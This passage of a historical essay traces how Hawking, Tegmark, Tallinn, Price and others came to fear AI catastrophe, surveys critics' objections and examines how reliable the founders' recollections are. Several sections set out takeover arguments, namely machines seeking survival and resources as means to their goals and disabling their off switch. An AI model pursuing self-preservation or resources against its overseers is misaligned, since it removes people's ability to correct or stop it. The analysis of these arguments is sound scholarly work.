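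Tony Cohn, a professor of automated reasoning at Leeds, thought full AI was many decades away because machines lacked common sense and performed badly in messy surroundings. Language models have since acquired much of the everyday knowledge he thought was missing. In any case, he objected to the timing, and Hawking had not given the BBC's audience a date.

Allan Tucker, a computer scientist at Brunel University, had a more basic objection. He said that people evolved to want to survive, and that it is very hard to build that motivation into a machine. Hawking had described humans and machines as rivals in an evolutionary race, but a machine that doesn't care whether it survives has no reason to compete with humans.

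Others were sympathetic. Bostrom told AFP that the danger wasn't immediate but that machines would eventually surpass people, which would bring significant existential risks. The anthropologist Daniela Cerqui was glad that someone from the "hard sciences" had spoken out. The writer in The Conversation shared Hawking's concern and traced it to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, who warned in 1967 that a very intelligent machine might appear within about a month of the first serious one. Hawking added no new arguments to those of Good and Solomonoff, but his fame brought the idea to people who had never heard of them.

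### Competence, not malice

Hawking gave a better argument in October 2015, when he answered questions from Reddit users. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) collects his answers on FLI's website. A teacher had complained that the press made Hawking sound afraid of evil robots. Hawking agreed that journalists often got this wrong, and said that the real risk "isn't malice but competence". He compared it to someone building a hydroelectric dam who floods an ants' nest without hating the ants.

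For the rest of the argument he credited Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher.

1. A designer can in principle give a machine any goal, so it need not want what evolved animals want.
2. Whatever the goal, the machine is more likely to achieve it if it keeps running and has more resources.
3. A very intelligent machine will therefore probably try to survive and to acquire resources, as a means to its goal.
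4. People need some of the same resources. If the machine is more capable than they are and its goal doesn't include their welfare, they lose.

This answers Tucker, much as Tallinn's point about the off switch does. Nobody has to build in a will to live.

The argument is strongest for open-ended goals. A machine told to calculate as many digits of pi as possible could always use another computer. One told to calculate the first million digits could finish on a laptop, but if its goal included being as certain as possible that they were right, it might look for more machines to check them. Step 4 also assumes that the builders fail to give the machine a suitable goal and don't notice the mistake in time.

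The evolutionary argument has a wider gap, because machines can improve faster than people without harming them, as cars and calculators did. Hawking needed a reason to expect conflict, and he gave one in his Reddit argument about machines' goals. The two arguments also suggest different remedies. If the danger is that people improve too slowly, they should upgrade themselves, as he recommended in 2001. The Reddit argument instead suggests research into how to choose a machine's goals, which he wanted to begin at once rather than "the night before the first strong AI is switched on".

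A biologist on Reddit objected that Hawking seemed to think of AI as a new species competing for resources, when only evolution makes creatures compete like that. Hawking agreed that one shouldn't assume machines have an animal's goals, then repeated his answer about Omohundro word for word. He didn't mention that his remarks to the BBC had given grounds for the objection.

Tegmark used the same example of ants and a green energy project at about the same time, in Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*. Hawking may have borrowed it, or Tegmark may have helped with Hawking's answers. Either way, the argument came from the group Hawking was now advising.

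### The last statements

In *LCFI Launch* (2016), his speech opening Huw Price's second Cambridge centre, Hawking said that he and a few others had called for more research in 2014 and that he was glad "someone was listening to me". He also warned that AI might develop "a will of its own" in conflict with ours, which is closer to the evil robots of newspaper stories than to his analogy of a dam flooding an anthill. In November 2017 he told *Wired* that AI might become a new form of life and replace people altogether. *Stephen Hawking Sounds the Alarm on Artificial Intelligence* (Emily Price, 2017) notes that he had made similar claims in earlier interviews.

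Hawking died in March 2018, and his family and colleagues completed *Brief Answers to the Big Questions* from his archive. Its chapter *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?* consists largely of earlier text, including long passages from the 2014 article that were originally Tegmark's or Russell's. The chapter also reuses the BBC warning, the Reddit ant analogy and the 2016 speech, so the idea that AI could develop a will of its own now appears a few paragraphs from the comparison to a dam-builder who is indifferent to the ants.

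Hawking reasons in the chapter that an earthworm's brain works much as a computer does, and that evolution rules out any difference in kind between a worm's brain and a person's. He concludes that computers can match or exceed human intelligence. The claim about evolution is doubtful. Evolution proceeds by small changes, but these can add up to a difference in kind, as when water cools by one more degree and freezes.

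Reviewers were less impressed in 2018 than in 2014. Mind Matters' *Stephen Hawking and the AI Apocalypse* (2018) quoted the science writer Michael Brooks, who found Hawking's remarks on AI "curiously prosaic", and asked whether doomsday headlines could substitute for deep knowledge of AI.

### Before or after the founders?

Four years before Bostrom founded FHI and eleven before Cambridge announced CSER, Hawking said that computers might take over, so he can't have got that worry from either institute. He had known Rees since the 1960s, when both were graduate students at Cambridge, but Rees cared much more about weapons and germs than about machines. Hawking doesn't say where he got the idea of computers that design computers. He could have read Good or Kurzweil, heard it from a colleague, or worked it out from Moore's law.

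Hawking called for safety research and made the argument about goals only after he had joined the founders' circle. His forecast also changed. In 1998 he thought little would happen for a century, but in May 2015 he told a Google conference that computers would overtake people within the next hundred years (Tegmark 2015, *Hawking AI speech*). He may have been impressed by the progress of AI, as many people were, or Tegmark and Russell may have persuaded him that the danger was nearer. They may also have only given him better words for an old worry. He wrote slowly and reused his answers, so a borrowed phrase is poor evidence that he changed his mind. He never explained why he agreed to sign in 2014.

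The 1998 lecture is therefore better evidence that Hawking became concerned independently than his more famous statements are, even though its argument is weaker. By 2014, his agreement with Tegmark and Russell added little to their own testimony.

Hawking's forecasts in physics also gave little reason to trust his dates for AI. In 1980 he gave even odds that physicists would find a complete theory of the universe within twenty years. In 1998 he admitted that the goal seemed about as far away as before, and gave the same odds for the next twenty. Physicists found no such theory in either period. This doesn't discredit him, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss two such forecasts a quarter of the time, but physics was at least his own subject.

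## Why were other physicists and philosophers not convinced?

The founders' stories describe what each of them had heard, read and believed by the time he became concerned. Colleagues who never became concerned may have heard, read and believed the same things, so the stories aren't enough to identify which of these things persuaded the founders.

A belief that almost all physicists share explains very little about why only a few become alarmed about superintelligence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 950 of every 1,000 physicists think the mind is a physical process, and that ten of the 1,000 become alarmed, all of whom hold this belief. A believer's chance of becoming alarmed is then 10 in 950, hardly more than the 10 in 1,000 for physicists in general. Now suppose that five of the ten were among just 20 physicists who had spent an evening with someone already alarmed. One in four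 of those 20 became alarmed, against about one in 200 of the others. The evening looks far more important than the belief, though it may have attracted people who were already curious.

People who are not worried about a risk rarely write essays explaining why. In January 2015, however, the literary agent John Brockman put one question to nearly two hundred scientists and writers, and published 186 responses as Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015). His prompt mentioned Bostrom's superintelligence and Rees's *Our Final Hour*, and quoted Hawking's warning to the BBC, so every respondent had at least heard of the concern. Five founders answered (Bostrom, Rees, Tallinn, Tegmark and Aguirre), as did many physicists who had not founded institutes. The comparison between the two groups is rough because Brockman invited people he knew. He also asked about thinking machines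 in general, so a respondent who left out the danger had not necessarily dismissed it.

### The same premises, without the alarm

Tegmark's argument from physics starts with the claim that a brain is an arrangement of particles that processes information. Other physicists accepted this but drew different conclusions. Carroll (2015), in *We Are All Machines That Think*, wrote that physics has a complete list of the particles and forces in everyday matter, which leaves no room for a separate life force. But he focused on the merging of people and machines, through devices that might one day feed data directly to the brain, and neither accepted nor rejected the idea of a catastrophe. Mather (2015), in *It's Going To Be A Wild Ride*, knew of no law of nature that prevents general AI and expected it fairly soon, because of the trillions of dollars going into electronics.

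In *Three Observations on Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Wilczek held that all intelligence is machine intelligence, and that natural and artificial intelligence differ only in how they are made. He had signed the 2014 article with Hawking, which made him the only one of these three physicists who had publicly called for research on the danger.

A cosmic perspective didn't persuade everyone either. Neither Freeman Dyson nor the cosmologist Lawrence Krauss was alarmed by thinking machines. Dyson had published a paper in 1979 on how life might survive for ever in an expanding universe, long before Rees or Tegmark wrote about humanity's distant future. Krauss shared their fear of nuclear war, having chaired the board of sponsors of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* for years and helped to present the Doomsday Clock.

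### How soon?

Rees (2015), in *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*, thought people disagreed about how fast the great changes would come but hardly at all about their direction. Cautious people, he wrote, expect the changes to take centuries rather than decades.

Dyson (2015), in the three-sentence *I Could Be Wrong*, wrote that he didn't believe thinking machines existed or were likely to exist in the foreseeable future. If he was wrong, "as I often am", his thoughts on the question of thinking machines were irrelevant, and if he was right, the question itself was irrelevant. He gave no reason for his forecast.

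Krauss (2015), in *What, Me Worry?*, did give one.

1. With the technology of 2015, a computer with the storage and processing power of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, which is within a factor of two of all the power humanity uses.
2. A brain uses about 10 watts, so it is about a million million times as efficient.
3. Computers' efficiency had been doubling about every three years, and a factor of a million million is about 40 doublings.
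4. Matching the brain would therefore take about 120 years, and probably a new way of computing as well.

The arithmetic is correct, but a machine needn't be as efficient as a brain to be dangerous. With a gigawatt, the output of a large power station, 13 doublings would be enough, and the wait would fall to 40 years. The 10 terawatts are also doubtful. The best supercomputers of the time performed about five billion operations a second for each watt, so Krauss's figure implies that a brain performs about $5\times10^{22}$ a second. Its connections pass fewer than $10^{15}$ signals a second, which leaves about fifty million operations for each signal. At a thousand operations per signal, 200 megawatts would already have been enough in 2015, but no one had the program.

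Aguirre was nearly as doubtful as Krauss about the near future. He told Edge that AGI had about a 1% chance of arriving within ten years and 10% within thirty. He suspected that matching human intelligence would take almost as much computation as evolution had used to produce it. His figures allowed for the possibility that he was wrong. If your analysis puts the chance near zero, but you think there is a one in five chance that it fails and experts give even odds, your estimate should be about 10%. Dyson admitted that he was often wrong but didn't make this adjustment.

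Aguirre also explained why a low probability didn't reassure him. He thought the first AGIs would probably be "insane", because engineers would cobble them together from parts that barely worked as a whole, whereas evolution had tested human minds over a very long time. He argued that nobody would have built the Large Hadron Collider if it had a 1% chance of making a black hole that consumed the world, and he wanted arguments about AI as compelling as the ones that had cleared the collider. That standard is hard to meet, since physicists could point to billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions and AI has no such record. But Aguirre was asking only for research, which costs little. He and Krauss disagreed more about how much doubt was acceptable than about when AGI would arrive.

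Other sceptics questioned whether progress would speed up at all. Gershenfeld, a physicist at MIT, pointed out in *Yes, But* (2015) that limits to growth usually set in just after an exponential trend starts to look like a revolution. He is right that every exponential ends, but the level at which it ends matters. If the limit for machines were a thousand times human ability, growth would have slowed by only about 0.1% when they matched people.

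The philosopher David Thorstad made a fuller case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He had worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which had close ties to FHI, so he was well placed to hear the arguments from their best advocates. He argues that good ideas become harder to find. Economists have estimated that doubling the density of computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He adds that one slow step can hold up a whole process, and that large increases in computing power have tended to produce much smaller gains in ability. In the equation for the intelligence explosion, Thorstad thinks $r$ is probably below 1. The best reply is that machines could supply the extra researchers themselves, since copying a program is far faster than training a physicist. Whether that outweighs the growing difficulty is an empirical question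 that neither side can settle by reasoning from Good's premises.

In their own accounts, the founders discuss timing more than any other substantive disagreement. Tegmark reported Rodney Brooks's doubts, and Price reported those of some of his colleagues.

### Can a machine want anything?

John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, denied that a computer could have a motive. He was famous for the Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for answering Chinese messages. The people outside think he understands them, but he is only shuffling symbols, and Searle held that computers do the same. He reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in the *New York Review of Books* in October 2014. New Savanna's *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite [biology]* (2017) quotes much of his argument, and Hibbard's *Comment on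 John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"* (2014) quotes its conclusion.

1. When a person adds 2 and 2, the addition really happens, whatever anyone else thinks. A calculator only passes through electrical states, which count as addition because people interpret them that way.
2. A machine whose thinking exists only in people's interpretation has no beliefs or desires of its own. Real ones require consciousness.
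3. A machine that set out to destroy humanity would need a real desire to do so.
4. Superintelligent computers rising up by themselves are therefore "not a real danger".

Searle allowed that a person might program robots to kill everyone. He also thought engineers might one day build a conscious artificial brain, if it reproduced what a real brain does and didn't merely simulate it. An artificial heart pumps blood, but a computer model of a heart doesn't.

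Bill Hibbard, who writes about AI safety, replied that Searle was wrong because the danger lies in what a machine does. Searle had conceded that an unconscious computer can fly aeroplanes and win at chess. A chess program has no conscious desire to win, yet it finds moves that beat you, and a program as good at gaining money or computing power would be just as hard to stop. The third premise is therefore false if "desire" means a conscious one. In *Searle vs Bostrom*, a discussion on the EA Forum, Forumite (2022) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers making a similar reply, that a superintelligent system's outputs matter whether or not it is conscious.

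Luciano Floridi, an Oxford philosopher whose book Searle reviewed alongside Bostrom's, accepted that machines can't think. But he wrote to The New York Review of Books that the pressing problem was what people's surroundings were enabling machines to do, even though the machines were no cleverer than a toaster. Ned O'Gorman, in The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), wasn't reassured either, because people already treat computers as having beliefs and desires.

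So Searle refuted a claim about malice that Bostrom's case doesn't need. His argument matters more for what humanity stands to lose. If he was right, the largest totals in *Astronomical Waste* are wrong, because they count digital minds. Replacing people with machines, which Rees can regard as the next stage of evolution, would also be worse than Rees supposes, because nobody would be there to enjoy the future that followed.

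In *Let's Get Prepared!*, Tegmark (2015) listed "Machines don't have goals" among eight ill-informed views and answered in one sentence that programmers give many AI systems goals. Price answered similar doubts by asking what intelligence does. Neither answer would have satisfied Searle about consciousness, but the argument that AI is dangerous doesn't require machines to be conscious.

### Would a more capable machine be dangerous?

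Krauss saw no obstacle in principle to a self-aware machine, but he thought people wouldn't lose control of one because they would create the conditions and the first algorithms. He compared the relationship to a partnership, in which people always give up some control and which they end when the drawbacks outweigh the benefits. "I see no difference if the partner is a human or a machine," he wrote. But he didn't say how anyone would leave a partner who could prevent it. People do get trapped with human partners who have more money or power, and Tallinn worries about a machine that has reason to disable its off switch.

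In an undated Big Think interview, *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking Fear a Robot Apocalypse*, he also suggested that machines that learned to think might develop consciences. Yudkowsky had an answer to this in one of the 2015 responses, which Häggström (2015) quotes at length in *What I think about What to Think About Machines That Think*. Following the philosopher David Hume, Yudkowsky argued that knowing how the world is, however completely, doesn't tell a mind what it ought to want. For any mind that prefers a happy civilisation to a heap of paperclips, one could build another that knows the same facts and prefers the paperclips. If engineers taught a machine to value examples of smiling people, it might seem to work well until it could fill the universe with tiny smiling faces. This argument shows that a clever machine could have terrible goals, but not how likely that is. A machine that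 learns from human writing might pick up something like a conscience along with the facts.

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing theory, rejected the founders' picture more thoroughly. He set out his view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and *Creative Blocks*, a 2012 Aeon essay.

1. A universal computer can simulate any physical process, including a brain, so AGI must be possible.
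2. What sets people apart is the ability to create new explanations. A mind either has this ability or lacks it, and more speed or memory doesn't add a higher kind.
3. Nobody knows how the ability works, so better chess programs bring AGI no closer.
4. A machine that had the ability would be a person, and could turn out good or evil as people do.
5. The danger it posed would be the old danger of bad ideas, and shackling its mind in advance would be tyranny.

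Deutsch shares his first premise with Tegmark, and he mentions Bostrom's example of a machine that turns the universe into paperclips, so he knew the argument. The best reply accepts his second premise. A mind of the human kind that ran a thousand times as fast would do a thousand years' thinking in a year, and it could copy itself. Many times in history, one people has destroyed another without being more intelligent. Price's "dumb optimizers" are also a worry on Deutsch's view, because a machine might cause great harm without ever creating an explanation.

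In the book, Deutsch also criticised Rees's even odds for civilisation's survival. He regarded any such figure as prophecy because the future depends on knowledge that nobody has yet created. That is a fair objection to treating 50% as a measurement, but people deciding how much to spend on preventing a pandemic still have to act on some estimate, and unknown discoveries may include weapons as well as cures.

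### Is the subject respectable?

In 2015 the philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world had the marks of an "urban legend", with a little scientific plausibility and a delicious shudder at the end. He listed its "illustrious converts", including Musk, Hawking and Chalmers, and asked with some irony how anyone could fail to take it seriously. Tallinn had wanted famous names to make people listen, but Dennett thought they helped explain how a poor idea had spread. He thought a more pressing danger was that people would hand authority to machines too stupid to deserve it.

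Wilks (2019), an AI researcher, argued in a lecture that science fiction had helped motivate the revival of the idea in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom says he read no science fiction as a boy, and even if it had influenced him, that wouldn't make the idea false.

Bostrom (2015) argued in *A Difficult Topic* that many senior intellectuals resisted because they hadn't heard of the recent work on superintelligence and fitted any complex new idea to a familiar cliché. This may be true of some of the 186. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who largely shares Yudkowsky's views, complained after reading only a minority of the responses that hardly anyone except the economist Robin Hanson argued the sceptical case with more than slogans. But Bostrom's explanation doesn't fit Searle, who had reviewed his book, or Deutsch and Thorstad.

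The founders mention the subject's bad reputation more than any other obstacle. It comes up in Tallinn's plan for Cambridge, Price's writing on reputation traps and Bostrom's remarks about cranks. Critics who explained themselves at length mostly had other objections. The founders may still be right about reputation, because academics who thought the subject wasn't worth their attention would seldom have written about it.

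### Who has changed his mind?

Wilczek became slightly less worried. In *Ecology of Intelligence*, published no later than 2019, he said that machines would take "decades, if not centuries" to overtake people because the necessary engineering didn't exist. But he still didn't think they were harmless. *Frank Wilczek's simple answer to three contentious questions about AI* quotes him from the same period as saying it would be very surprising if an AI couldn't be conscious, creative and evil.

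Carroll became more openly sceptical. In *AI Thinks Different*, a 2023 episode of his podcast, he argued that language models don't represent the world as people do and lack human feelings and motives, so words such as "intelligence" and "values" mislead people about them.

Dennett became more worried about AI. In 2023 he wrote in the *Atlantic* that programs able to pass for human beings were the most dangerous artefacts in history and could destroy human freedom, because they had become convincing enough to ruin the trust society depends on. He was still not predicting a takeover by superintelligence, and he died the following year.

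Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist with a doctorate in physics, changed his mind more completely. He had long thought that machines able to rival human minds were very far off, but in a 2023 interview he said that the progress of language models had shaken his deepest beliefs and that AI might soon eclipse humanity. He had not expected such simple networks to produce anything like thought. He was persuaded by seeing machines do what he had thought they couldn't, rather than by a new philosophical argument.

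Aguirre was already worried in 2015, but he wrote then that people neither could nor should try to stop AI development in general. Ten years later he went much further and called for an immediate pause on AGI.

Dyson died in 2020 and Searle in September 2025, and neither seems to have changed his mind. At an award ceremony in Berlin in September 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Deutsch to imagine a future language model that worked out a theory of quantum gravity and could explain how it had done so and why it had chosen the problem. Deutsch said that would change his mind.

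## How reliable are the founders' own accounts?

The founders mostly explained their alarm years after it began, often to people whose money or help they wanted. Dyson, Krauss and Searle, by contrast, gave their reasons for not worrying while they still held them. Dated newsletters, event notices and papers help check some of the founders' stories. Most of the errors found concern when something happened, and the reasons it happened are much harder to check.

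### A resolution in the wrong year

In 2022 Tegmark told Wiblin and Harris that he resolved on 1 January 2015 to stop idle complaining, and that this led him to start FLI and hold its first conference in Puerto Rico. That can't be right. FLI had held its launch in May 2014. According to *2015*, the institute's review of its year (Conn 2015), the conference brought together about 80 people from 2 to 5 January 2015, so it must have been planned before the resolution.

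In *Life 3.0*, published five years before the interview, Tegmark gave the correct year, 2014. The book includes a photograph of the five founders celebrating FLI's incorporation with sushi on 23 May 2014. Tegmark also remembers dancing on a Puerto Rico beach as 2015 began, with the conference about to start.

Other records from 2014 agree with the book. On 20 August, Tegmark answered questions about existential risk and AI safety on Reddit, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Max Tegmark Ask Max Anything on Reddit* (2014). Two weeks later, in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, Tegmark (2014) discussed Yudkowsky's hope for a superintelligence designed to safeguard humanity and argued that physics might make this even harder than it looks.

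The slip doesn't change the order of events, since Tegmark still made the resolution before he founded the institute. But the podcast's introduction repeats the wrong date as fact, so anyone who relies on it will pass on an impossible story. Tegmark had already described machines outsmarting people in his answer to Edge's 2013 question, a year before the resolution, so the resolution may explain why he acted but not why he was worried.

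A later memory can be more reliable than an early record. Conn wrote that Musk announced a $10 million donation at the end of the conference. Tegmark says Musk deliberately named no sum, because his company SpaceX was about to launch a rocket and didn't want competing headlines. Tegmark's version is more believable, although he published it two years later, because he was on the stage and can explain the secrecy.

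### When did Tallinn first read Yudkowsky?

Tallinn has given different dates for when he discovered Yudkowsky's writing. He said "2007 or 2008" in the 2015 talk published by the Future of Life Institute and 2009 in his conversation with Edge. At Effective Altruism Global in 2018, he named the blog Overcoming Bias but gave no date. Mara Hvistendahl's 2019 *Guardian* profile of him dates the discovery to 2007 and names a different text, Yudkowsky's early essay *Staring into the Singularity*. In April 2026 Tallinn said it was 2008, or perhaps 2007, while he was still at Skype.

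The earlier dates are more likely. Yudkowsky wrote for Overcoming Bias from late 2006 until early 2009, and his posts alternated with those of the economist Robin Hanson. Tallinn remembers finding this so inconvenient that he wrote software to extract Yudkowsky's posts and put them in order. He then emailed Yudkowsky, and they met in March 2009. If he had started reading that January, he would have had less than three months to do all this. The two places are easier to reconcile, because he could have found the essay and the blog in either order.

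The date Tallinn began reading the essays matters because he says Yudkowsky's reasoning persuaded him. If he had read them for a year or more before the café meeting, he had plenty of time to look for mistakes without Yudkowsky there to impress him. If he began only weeks before, his impression of the man may have mattered more.

Tallinn's strategy of lending his reputation may also have been less deliberate than it now looks. In the 2015 talk he said he didn't remember making an explicit plan, and saw only "in retrospect" that he could speak for the argument in public and approach AI companies.

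### What Price wrote, and what Tallinn remembered

In 2015 Tallinn quoted the opening of Price's *New York Times* essay word for word, and said he had convinced Price that the issues "warranted immediate action". Speaking from memory three years later, Tallinn said the essay "explicitly" gave his practical reputation as the reason Price began taking existential risk seriously.

The essay contains no such sentence. Price wrote that he was "intrigued, and also impressed" by Tallinn's commitment, but he attributed his concern to his own arguments. Tallinn also remembered Price as having heard the case "many times" before, but the essay doesn't mention how often.

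Tallinn had turned a favourable impression into a stated reason, which happens to support his own theory that reputations make people listen. He was roughly right about the substance, though. According to *Playing with Technological Dominoes*, the Future of Life Institute's profile of Price, Price was startled in 2011 that someone so successful in the computer industry took the danger seriously. The profile is not independent of Tallinn, who co-founded and funded the institute that published it.

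According to the profile, the three founders also agreed to set up CSER in February 2012, at the meeting that Tallinn's public lecture made possible. Elsewhere, Price dates the first plans to that spring and the centre's existence online to June, five months before Cambridge announced the centre. Each of these dates could reasonably count as the founding, because the centre began as a series of conversations.

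### Can people say what changed their minds?

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often can't observe what causes their judgements. When asked why they chose something, people give a plausible cause, much as a stranger would.

In one of their experiments, researchers in a shop laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 people which was the best. From left to right, 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% chose each pair. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, almost everyone denied that it could have mattered. If position really made no difference, each pair should have attracted about 13 people. The actual numbers were about 6, 9, 16 and 21, and a standard test of the gap gives

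$$\frac{(6-13)^2+(9-13)^2+(16-13)^2+(21-13)^2}{13}\approx 10.6$$

Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 70 tries.

In 2014, Ben Newell and David Shanks questioned what this proves, pointing out that the stockings' position may have influenced choices only indirectly. If a shopper examines the stockings from left to right and switches to the next pair whenever it seems at least as good, she will tend to end up with a pair on the right. "These seemed the best" is then an honest report of how she decided. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon had argued in 1980 that people can report accurately on thoughts they are attending to, especially while they are still having them. Reports become less reliable when people answer later or have to infer a cause.

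In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked them to choose the more attractive one. In some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. The participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they often explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes praising features that only the rejected face had.

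Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2013. People detected 80% of the swaps when a trained interviewer first helped them recall in detail how they had chosen. People can therefore know more about their decisions than a quick answer suggests. But when a podcast host asks a founder why he cares about extinction, the founder usually gives a quick answer that he has given before.

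Taking up existential risk also differs from choosing stockings in that it takes months, and most of the founders wrote down arguments they had clearly thought about. Their reports of which arguments they considered are probably reliable. It is much harder for them to know which argument made the difference, or whether they would have accepted it from somebody else.

Each founder also tends to credit the kind of cause he already believes in. Tallinn trusts logic and credits an argument. Price studies scientific reputation and credits a man of good reputation. Tegmark, who calls himself a "doer", credits a resolution to do something. They may know themselves well, but an acquaintance could probably have guessed the same causes. Price's account is the most convincing of the three, because philosophers don't usually like to admit that the speaker impressed them more than the argument.

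### What memory gets wrong

Tegmark remembered the day and month of his resolution but got the year wrong. A 1987 study by the psychologist William Friedman found a similar pattern among people in Ohio who had felt an earthquake nine months earlier. On average, they placed the time of day within about an hour but were wrong about the month by nearly two. People work out calendar dates from whatever details they remember instead of storing the dates themselves, and New Year's Day is much easier to recognise than one year among several.

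Vivid memories aren't necessarily accurate either. Ulric Neisser and Nicole Harsch asked students the morning after the *Challenger* disaster how they had heard the news, and asked 44 of them again about two and a half years later. A quarter were wrong about every detail scored, and many were confident. This is a reason for caution about Tegmark's account of his tears in the pedestrian tunnel and Price's account of his conversation in the taxi. However, both men published their accounts within about three years of the events, and Tallinn confirms that the taxi ride took place.

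People also misremember what they used to think. In 1973 George Goethals and Richard Reckman recorded high-school students' views on busing pupils to integrate schools. Days later, some of the students joined a discussion in which a well-prepared student, secretly working for the researchers, argued against their views. Many changed their minds. When the researchers asked them to recall their original opinions, they remembered views much closer to their new ones, and didn't think the discussion had changed their minds.

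People who believe they have changed may also make the opposite mistake and exaggerate how different they used to be. In 1984 Michael Conway and Michael Ross reported on students who had taken a study-skills course that didn't improve their grades. The students remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, so they thought they had improved.

Aguirre may have done something similar. In 2025 he recalled that the subject had been "pleasantly abstract" about ten years earlier, but he was already worried enough in January 2015 to warn Edge about "insane" machines.

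The best comparison may be John Dean, the White House lawyer who testified in 1973 about his conversations with President Nixon. Neisser later compared the testimony with Nixon's secret tapes and found that Dean got many details wrong and exaggerated his own role, but was right that Nixon was involved in a cover-up. A founder can likewise misremember the words and the year but be right about what happened overall.

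### Stories for an audience

The founders also had reasons to be selective about which facts they shared. The University of Cambridge's 2012 announcement promised to give the issues "prominence and academic respectability", and a new centre that needed donors and staff had little to gain from dwelling on its founders' doubts. In 2021 the university submitted the work of Price and colleagues to Britain's national research assessment, which helps determine each university's public funding. The entry's title included "Building a Field and Influencing Policy". Conn's review of 2015, sent to FLI's supporters, called the year "amazing".

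Sometimes the problem is how a founder tells the story more than whether it is true. Tegmark opens *Life 3.0* with a fictional "Tale of the Omega Team", in which a small group takes over the world with AI, and closes it with "The Tale of the FLI Team". The second tale has a small group of friends, a moment of despair and a last-minute crisis over Musk's donation. Every incident may have happened, but an account of committee meetings would have been just as true and much less likely to inspire volunteers.

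CSER simplified Rees's story in its summary of a panel held for the centre's tenth anniversary. According to the summary, he was in the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament as a student, then attended the Pugwash conferences in the 1980s, and had always been a "concerned scientist". He told the Academy of Achievement that he belonged to the campaign in the 1980s. He could have been a member in both periods, since the campaign already existed when he was a student in the 1960s. His 2003 book is much firmer evidence of early concern than either recollection.

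Tallinn is unusually open about the motives that can shape what people say about existential risk. In April 2026 he said he tries not to state his probability of doom because he doesn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy or undermine his own efforts. He also said the heads of AI companies might acknowledge existential risk because they believe in it, or because it makes them look more legitimate to the talented people they want to hire. The same reasoning applies to the head of an institute and to a donor who wants others to join him.

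One way to allow for these pressures is to compare a founder's later account with what he said before they applied. In 2022 Price described CSER as a counterweight for "flakey" subjects. He had used the same word with reporters in November 2012, when he said the aim was to push the concern forward "in the respectable scientific community". His later account of that motive is therefore accurate, not a flattering afterthought.

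### Historians look for other causes

Historians and critics of the field put less weight on the founders' stories about taxis and resolutions. In *X-Risk* (2020), Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas who worked with FHI, describes how people came to think human extinction was possible. Religious prophecies of the end of the world gave history a purpose and a final judgement, which extinction does not. Moynihan argues that thinkers could take extinction seriously only once they doubted that the universe would preserve or replace what people value. This explains why Rees and Bostrom could worry about extinction when a medieval scholar could not, but not why they did when most of their colleagues, who inherited the same ideas, did not.

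Émile Torres, who once worked in the field and is now one of its strongest critics, gives ideology a larger role. In *Human Extinction* (2023), Torres traces changes in how people thought about the subject to new scientific discoveries, weapons and ethical ideas. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Torres, goes further. It argues that seven overlapping movements, whose initials form the acronym, grew partly out of twentieth-century eugenics and now drive the race to build artificial general intelligence. They include transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a moral priority.

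This fits Bostrom best. He was active among the Extropians, and one of his categories of existential risk in 2002 was a future in which humanity survives but never becomes "posthuman". Someone who doesn't want that future wouldn't call losing it a catastrophe. Critics also point to an email he sent to the Extropians' list in the 1990s, which used a racial slur and claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people. In January 2023, after hearing that someone was searching the archive, Bostrom published an apology in which he repudiated the email and said he didn't support eugenics as people commonly understand the term. The email is important evidence about him and his circle, but it doesn't explain why he thought humanity might die out.

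The theory fits Rees much less well. He came to the subject through arms control, although he too looks forward to redesigned humans on Mars. The theory is also a poor guide to what people now want. Tegmark, for example, shares the hope that life will spread through space, but he campaigns to ban superintelligence.

*Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (2020), by the CSER philosopher Simon Beard and Torres, divides the field's history into three waves. The first was transhumanist and centred on Bostrom. Longtermism and effective altruism shaped the second, and the third draws on subjects such as disaster studies and environmental science. On this account, the field never had a single set of motives, and the founders' reasons may have had little influence on someone who joined CSER to study ecosystems.

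Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues emphasise networks and money in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). They argue that web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions have produced a community whose members keep reinforcing one another's views. The founders' own records contain evidence for this. A photograph in Conn's review shows all five FLI founders at a dinner in June 2015 with Bostrom and both a former president and the then director of Yudkowsky's institute. Tallinn told the Puerto Rico audience that he had hoped CSER would set off a rivalry between Oxford and Cambridge, but that there was "too much sense of community" for that.

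Networks and money explain the field's growth better than they explain the founders' first beliefs. Bostrom published his main paper in 2002 and Rees his book in 2003, before effective altruism had a name or a large donor. Tallinn was already rich when he became convinced, and he then became a donor.

Donors could shape the field without changing anyone's mind. Suppose that 1,000 academics are worried about ten neglected dangers, 100 about each, and that donors pay for three institutes, all devoted to the danger the donors fear most. Each of the three founders can truthfully say that money didn't influence his beliefs, but the public will still hear far more about that danger than about the other nine. Even an honest founder can't answer this criticism from memory, because he had no way to observe the institutes that nobody funded.

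### The founders' side

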